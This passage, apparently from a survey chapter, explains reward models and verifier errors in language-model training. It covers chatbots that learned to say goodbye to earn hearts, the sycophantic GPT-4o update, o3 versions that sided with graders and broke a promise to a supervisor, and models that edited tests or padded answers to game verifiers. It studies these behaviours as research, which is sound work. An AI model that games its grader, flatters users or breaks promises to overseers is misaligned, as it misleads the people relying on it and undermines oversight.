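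Some developers avoid reanalysis. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes an ECMWF model trained only on observations. *DAWP* (2025) presents a similar system for satellite data and argues that reanalysis loses information because it uses only some of the raw observations and resamples them to a regular grid.

ERA5's errors cannot carry over to these models, but the gaps in observations that made reanalysis attractive remain. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists obstacles that include sparse coverage, instruments of varying accuracy, and the difficulty of capturing the whole state of the atmosphere without a physical model.

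WeatherNext 3 learns both from ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data and from satellite images, rainfall estimates and station readings. Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training, and the model forecast temperatures at those stations with substantially lower errors than competing global models did.

But an early version had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The team added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations and filled them with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. This greatly reduced the biases without making forecasts worse at the stations kept out of training. But few of those stations are in the regions that had the biases, so they provide little evidence on whether the artificial readings there are right.

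## Reward models: learned scores in place of votes and clicks

No instrument measures how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers show someone two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, or they record what users click. One person's choice is a noisy outcome, because someone else might well choose differently. Reinforcement learning also requires a grade for every new answer the policy writes. One training run at Meta, described below, had about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, which is far more than people could read. Developers therefore train a reward model on the reactions they have and use it to grade the new answers.

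Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ),

where g = r_A − r_B is the gap between the scores. This is the same formula that turned a pneumonia patient's points into a risk of death. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 0.4 means 60%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Training adjusts the scores to lower −log P for the choices people made, the same cross-entropy loss Levy used with market prices. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the loss is lowest at P = 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. The disagreement among voters averages out, and the gap estimates the expected outcome of a vote. Most pairs get only one vote, but the network gives similar answers similar scores, so it averages over many related pairs.

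Averaging votes doesn't remove a bias they share. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways a reward model can go wrong about length. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the model then extends the pattern to lengths at which it no longer holds. Or informative answers may tend to be both long and good, and the model learns to reward length itself, even when it comes from padding. The problem can also come from the voters. If people prefer answers that agree with them, an accurate reward model will learn to reward agreement, and more votes will only reinforce that pattern.

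### Click rates for ad text

Meta lets advertisers ask a language model for variations on their ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model for this feature on predicted click rates. Advertisers had already tested several human-written texts for the same ad, keeping the image, title and target audience fixed, so the researchers could attribute differences in clicks to the text. They kept texts with at least 2,000 views, formed about 7 million pairs, and labelled the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred.

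Each label combines thousands of reactions but is still noisy. Suppose one text has a true click rate of 3.3% and another 3.1%. With 2,000 views each, the difference between their observed rates has a standard error of 0.56 percentage points, so the better text gets the higher observed rate only 64% of the time. The reward model agreed with the labels on about 57% of new pairs, barely better than guessing. If every pair were as close as this one, 57% agreement would mean that the model picked the text with the higher true click rate 75% of the time.

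The researchers then trained the language model with PPO to raise the reward model's score, with penalties for long texts and for moving too far from the original model. The score rose reliably, but after enough steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers chose a version from before this happened, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human judgments.

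The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 US advertisers. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either the new model, AdLlama, or one trained to imitate a curated set of ads. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions. The click rate was about 3.3% for those with AdLlama and 3.1% for the others, a relative difference of 6.7% (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Advertisers with AdLlama also created more ad variations, averaging 19.9 compared with 16.8.

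This grade came from real clicks, so errors in the reward model could not inflate it. But clicks are a stand-in for purchases, and Jiang and colleagues chose them because purchases are rarer and therefore much noisier. So the test shows that AdLlama attracted more clicks, but it doesn't show whether AdLlama increased sales.

In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (2023), Han, Wei and colleagues argued that one user's spending or continued use depends on too many other things to serve as a reward. They proposed comparing two groups of users with a statistical test and training on which group did better, but tried this only in numerical experiments.

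### Predicted hearts for a chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction, but they do so for only about 0.1% of messages. Even with a million messages in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' heart rates has a standard error of about 4.5% of the rate.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts, using a million conversations, a tenth of which had received one. They then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score was compared with the change in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured in live tests, and the correlation was 0.95. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so this result could not show whether the scores would remain accurate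 for a model that had been.

The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights on predicted hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Predicted heart score | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
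|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 (+18%) | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 (+33%) | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The predicted gains were larger than the real ones, but both predictions fall within the 95% intervals for the live results (0.7–18.7% and 18.7–37.4%). Those intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat messages as independent even though one user can send many. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts fairly well, even at the highest weight, and the damage was to things that hearts don't measure.

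Both versions trained on hearts tended to end conversations. The one with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish, and the one with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation, but saying goodbye early does not make a conversation pleasant.

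Ending conversations early could also raise the measured rate without getting any more hearts. Getting one heart in 800 messages instead of 1,000 raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.125%, an increase of 25%.

The other main change was that answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The largest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Length hardly changed, because the team had made sure that the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with it (0.10). The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

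Han and colleagues considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. They suggest that a better design would reward hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. That design would still rely on another reward model for the helpfulness score. The value of hearts to users is also uncertain. People who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but this is only a correlation.

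### Why the best of 100 disappoints

As in the refugee simulation, choosing by a model's estimates inflates the grade. For a simple example, suppose the true quality of candidate answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error, also with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, and so a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.

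The winner's true quality is only about half of that. For a candidate with score s, the expected quality is

s × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)) = s/2,

which gives about 1.8. The winner is usually a good answer that the reward model also happens to overrate.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
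| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Noise in real outcomes also inflates the winner's score. If an evaluator tried each of 100 candidates once and the results had a noise variance of 1, the top scorer would again appear to be worth 3.5 but really be worth 1.8. New trials of that candidate would average 1.8 and reveal the overestimate, whereas rerunning a fixed reward model would give 3.5 every time. Averaging ten trials of every candidate would cut the noise variance to 0.1, and the top scorer would then really be worth about 2.4, close to the best available.

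The difference matters even more in training, because a fixed reward model rewards the same flaw on every pass through the data, which pushes the policy steadily toward it. Luck raises the scores of different answers on each pass, so it has no such steady effect.

In this example, true quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but half as fast as the score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse at the extremes, as they did when a straight line fitted to drug doses recommended the fatal maximum. Ad texts that get worse as their scores rise are another example.

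### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements of how true quality rises and falls as a policy trains against a reward model. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of votes, so they replaced human voters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

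They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability. Choosing the best of n answers produces a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for the best of 100. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(α − β log d)

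for reinforcement learning. In both formulas, α reflects the initial gain and β the damage from optimizing too far. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers often use a penalty on KL divergence as a safeguard, but it only had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting point.

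These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they leave out any gap between what people vote for and what they really want. Several later studies share this limitation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall even in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

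Another remedy is to collect new votes on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds of this would add βd log k to the final score if α and β stayed the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimization but helps less with each round. In the formula, new votes reduce only the damage that β describes and do not recover the quality lost to ordinary random error in the scores, as in the best-of-100 example.

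Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Raising K above log M therefore adds risk but little benefit. More data also helps slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. These experiments also used a large reward model in place of people.

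Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, and this can mislead them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. But story-writing policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons.

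With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained by a reasoning judge with no special training. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Using a larger judge generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

The comparison may favor the verdict-only judges, however. The gold model that rated the stories was also a verdict-only judge that the team had trained by the same method, so it may share some of their errors. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The decline from 803 to 501 is better evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set does not guarantee good results in training, since the same gold model gave both ratings.

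### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favor agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. The company did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so how much the new reward contributed is unknown.

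Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had reacted well, completing the rollout on April 25. Within two days it was clear that something was wrong, and on April 28 the company began restoring the earlier version.

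The live test could not catch this problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A live test can show that a reward model predicts thumbs-ups, hearts or clicks badly, but not that people give a thumbs-up to answers that are bad for them. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

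Some possible harms are far more serious than flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a New York Times investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A count of thumbs-up reactions leaves out outcomes like these, although these cases do not show what the April update caused, and some warnings reached the company before it.

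OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when live tests look good. This gives expert testers more say. Their opinions are less precise than data from thousands of users, but in this case they were the only evidence that correctly indicated a problem.

### Reward-seeking

A chatbot that overuses "bye" has learned one particular error in its reward model. A policy might instead learn the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want.

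To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents stating that OpenAI's automated grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each side wanted but not how any AI system had responded. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is favoring the grader over users.

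The documents need to say that users prefer the opposite of what the grader prefers. In earlier trials, the documents described only one side's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please users.

The team applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European law. The results changed little during training when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

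Another experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
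| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An evaluation in which honesty appeared to earn the reward would therefore have made the late version look safer.

Models that have learned to cheat show a similar pattern. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks with a reward for passing tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 percentage points toward the grader's preferred coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating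 apparently came with a broader tendency to follow the grader.

The evidence on how reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. The results also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, since the versions studied had no safety training. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, the cause might be flawed documents.

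If the tendency is real, correcting a reward model will not be enough to remove it. If developers stop rewarding unnecessary goodbyes, a policy that has learned only that habit should lose it with more training. But a reward-seeking policy could adapt to the corrected reward model and exploit its remaining errors. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their test during training, because a sudden rise in the grader's influence could be an early sign that the reward favors something the developers did not intend. They have not yet shown that the test would give a warning in time.

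## Controlled experiments: random error against systematic error in training

Chatbot developers can't measure exactly how much quality they lose to a reward model's errors, because they don't know the true quality of each answer. Even the best-known measurements of overoptimization used a second reward model as a stand-in for true quality. For some simpler tasks, a program can compute the true score. Researchers can then train one policy on that score and others on deliberately faulty versions of it, and compare the true scores of all the policies.

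### A task with a computable true score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain security decisions. An ordered list of rules decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features of the request, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. For each decision, the program finds every minimal sufficient reason. A set of features is a minimal sufficient reason if it settles the decision whatever the other features are, and would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set.

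The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. The explanation's true score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. P is precision, the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. R is recall, the share of a minimal reason's features that the explanation cites, using whichever minimal reason it covers best.

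Suppose three features determine a decision, and an explanation includes those three plus five irrelevant ones. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.75/1.375 = 0.55. An explanation that includes only the three relevant features scores 1.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of faulty verifier:

- One checks only that the explanation states the right decision.
- One checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and ignores padding with irrelevant features.
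- One measures recall alone, so it ignores padding too.
- One randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited.
- One cannot tell certain similar features apart.
- One works from an outdated list with a rule missing.
- One uses a language model to identify the cited features.

### Selection error

Before training, the team measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and one that chooses at random has 0.5. The team also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic (its scores averaged above the true ones) or pessimistic (its scores averaged below them).

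Selection error matters because the training method, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. If two explanations deserve scores of 0.9 and 0.6, a verifier that gives them 0.5 and 0.2 is off by 0.4 on each, but training still favors the better explanation by the right margin. A verifier that gives them 0.7 and 0.8 is off by only 0.2 on each, but it makes training favor the worse explanation.

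The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each verifier. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 test cases from rule lists not used in training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average error of its scores | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
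| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Random flips, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random flips, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random flips, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Enough features cited | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |

Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average. In the first run with the verifier that checks whether explanations cite enough features, the verifier's score on the test cases reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with features, citing 7.5 on average by the end. A check on length would have missed the problem because the explanations became slightly shorter.

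Verifiers that mostly ranked answers in the right order did little or no harm, even when their scores were far off. By the end of training, the verifier with outdated rules was scoring explanations 0.31 and 0.38 too low in its two runs, yet both policies finished within the range of the exact runs. The decision-only verifier failed because almost every explanation stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, it gave all the answers the same score, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

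Random flips weakened the training signal. A flip rate of 15% is high here, because with ten features the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. At that rate, the true score ended below its starting point, about as low as with the verifier that ignored padding.

The claim that optimistic verifiers are more harmful therefore depends on a further adjustment. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula

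damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the loss of true score compared with exact training, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps in which the answers received different scores. They found β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first padding run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, close to the actual loss of 0.20. With random flips, every step changed the policy (u = 1). The padding runs did similar damage in 55–66% as many steps.

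### What replicated

The team repeated the experiment with different software and a second small model. In the closest match to the original setup, the verifier that checks for enough features reduced performance by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while random flips at 15% reduced it by only 0.018 and 0.012. This is better evidence that optimism is more harmful, because it doesn't depend on the adjustment for skipped steps.

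The amount of damage did not replicate. Padding reduced quality by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The original formula had predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first of these runs, but the actual loss was 0.084. The team tested and ruled out several explanations, including the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision. Selection error and the direction of the bias therefore help predict what kind of failure a verifier will cause, but not how much it will reduce quality.

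The experiments also used only one training method and no model above 4 billion parameters, and several verifiers were run only once in the original experiment. Noise did far more harm when training settings were less stable. In an earlier version without a limit on the size of each update, random flips at 15% reduced the true score to 0.083, and one run on the exact score fell to 0.401.

A test on 14 real access policies was inconclusive because the task was so easy that the models learned nothing from most training steps. When the team tested the earlier models on five of these policies, the one that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779. Citing nearly every feature lowered its precision only slightly on these policies, so even an exactly computed score can reward padding if its definition allows it.

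### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. It trained two models using verifiers with either random or systematic errors. A random error is equally likely for every right answer, or for every wrong one. A systematic error depends on something about the answer, such as its format, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 500 steps.

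| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
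| Accepts any answer with a certain coding term | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic rejections only delayed training, because the models learned to avoid them. A verifier that rejected every answer written in English caused a longer delay, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic acceptances caused more lasting damage, but how much depended on which feature of an answer triggered them. Suppose a model gets 20% of problems right when it works through them and 2% right when it writes code. A verifier that accepts every answer containing code gives coded answers a reward of 1 and worked answers an average of 0.2. Training then favors code, and accuracy falls toward 2%. If the verifier instead accepts every answer with a polite opening, the model can add the opening and still work through the problem. Once every answer has the opening, every answer gets a reward of 1, so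 the model stops improving but keeps the ability it already had.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues ran about 60 more experiments, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They measured how often the untrained model used the phrase, and the phrase's conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average true advantage of answers that contain the phrase, and it is positive when those answers are better than the model's other answers. Four of the runs show the pattern.

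| Share of initial answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two verifiers would wrongly accept a similar share of answers at the start of training, but one caused a plateau and the other a collapse. The fourth verifier did almost no harm because its phrase was fairly rare and was associated with wrong answers, so the model stopped using it as it learned to solve the problems.

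The researchers also compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, while errors on both sides did not.

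The same verifier can affect two models differently. A model trained to follow instructions never used the coding term, so accepting that term did no harm. But accepting near misses, which had only held back the other models, made this one collapse at all but the smallest tolerance. An error rate measured before training doesn't measure how often the policy will later trigger the error or what it will lose by doing so. Similarly, in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, in tests with ten random seeds.

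When a correct verifier was used in every tenth training step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing whatever the faulty verifier rewarded, alongside correct working.

The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. However, the researchers designed the errors themselves, and real verifiers can have several interacting faults.

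### When random errors lower the final result

Random errors mostly slow learning because they shrink the difference between right and wrong answers without reversing it. Let f be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and g the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f, so the difference is

J = 1 − f − g.

J = 1 when the verifier makes no errors. If it accepts every right answer but also half of the wrong ones, J = 0.5 and the training signal is half as strong. At J = 0 there is no signal, and below 0 training favors wrong answers. J also scales the measured gap between two agents if the judge has the same error rates on both.

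Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. But random errors can also lower the final result, because they can slow learning and training runs usually have a fixed number of steps. OLMo, for example, reached 80.0% with random rejections and 93.5% without them.

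A penalty on KL divergence can make the loss permanent. In the simplest case, maximizing J × reward − β × divergence has the same solution as maximizing the full reward with a penalty coefficient of β/J. At J = 0.4, the penalty is effectively 2.5 times as strong, and extra training steps won't remove the difference.

The size of the loss varies greatly between studies. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. Their Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no limit on update size, and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring the limit recovered about six points in a short test, so part of the loss came from the training setup.

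When the errors are random, it is less clear whether accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code in which accepting wrong answers did more harm at the same J. In the arithmetic experiments, however, OLMo did worse when right answers were randomly rejected, and Qwen did worse when wrong answers were randomly accepted. The case for preferring a pessimistic verifier therefore depends mainly on systematic errors.

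Some systematic errors are also harmless because the policy never learns to exploit them. In a study by Zhang, faulty software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. But a policy can learn mistakes from wrong reference answers without taking any shortcut that looks deliberate. When Zhu and Kang replaced every reference answer with one of the model's own errors, average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 9.8 points lower than after training on correct answers.

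The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a math benchmark from completely random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why, and one suspected cause is that the model had already seen the test questions. A good score after noisy training is therefore weak evidence that the noise was harmless, unless the study also tests random rewards or uses newer questions.

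### An accurate checker that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied checkers that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Rule-based checkers were almost always right when they accepted an answer. But on four math datasets they rejected 5–22% of correct answers, often because the answer was in a different format, such as 45° instead of π/4. On a general science dataset, they rejected 42–65% of correct answers.

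To recover these answers, the researchers added a language model that rechecked everything the rules rejected. They first tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model without further training, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of checking. They also tested another specialized model called general-verifier. The table shows each checker's average precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the checker accepts) on math answers that the rules had rejected. It then shows the best benchmark scores of policies trained with each checker on two math datasets and one science dataset.

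| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Math, first dataset | Math, second dataset | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Off-the-shelf model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the checker more accurate on the fixed test but worse for training. On the first dataset, the checker's rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while the policy's real accuracy fell, because the policy had learned to submit meaningless answers that the checker accepted. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on the second dataset and 200 on the science dataset. On the science dataset, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training (35.9 compared with 36.4).

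The fixed test missed this because it contained ordinary attempts by other models, and nothing had led those models to submit meaningless answers. The security experiment's test could predict padding because it included padded explanations.

Testing a checker with meaningless answers helps, but it doesn't reliably predict whether policies will exploit the checker in training either. The off-the-shelf model accepted 24% of near-empty answers, compared with 30% for its fine-tuned version, yet no policy exploited the off-the-shelf model during training. Huang and colleagues suspect their policies were too weak to find the flaw. That can't be the full explanation, since a policy trained from the same starting model found the flaw in the fine-tuned checker.

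General-verifier is also fine-tuned and worked well on all three datasets, so fine-tuning itself is not necessarily the cause. The most resistant checkers were trained to give a verdict directly instead of writing out their reasoning first. When one of them was used in a training run on the first dataset, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward throughout. The reference reward came from GPT-4o, whose verdicts closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers, so it approximates the truth well but not exactly.

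### Weak and strong verifiers for rubrics

Many questions in medicine and science have no single right answer, so developers grade responses with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak verifier (the model that does the grading), GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both verifiers' grades with those of a panel of three leading models from different companies. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

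Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of a policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Both verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

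Part of the rise may come from inconsistent grading rather than exploitation. A verifier that grades borderline criteria inconsistently will give some new wrong credits at every check, and these make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements run out. Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, are stronger evidence of harm. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept improving.

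The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should move closer together as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak verifier, they stopped converging midway through training and were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak verifier's own scores kept rising almost to the end.

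A strong verifier could not make up for a poor rubric. When the panel of models compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts. But it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without the rubric. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

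Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, and the panel's models could share errors with one another or with the verifiers. But the rubrics may explain the result. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. As with the verifier that ignored irrelevant features, a policy could gain much more by adding material than it could lose by padding.

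## Language-model judges: correcting estimates with a few trusted labels

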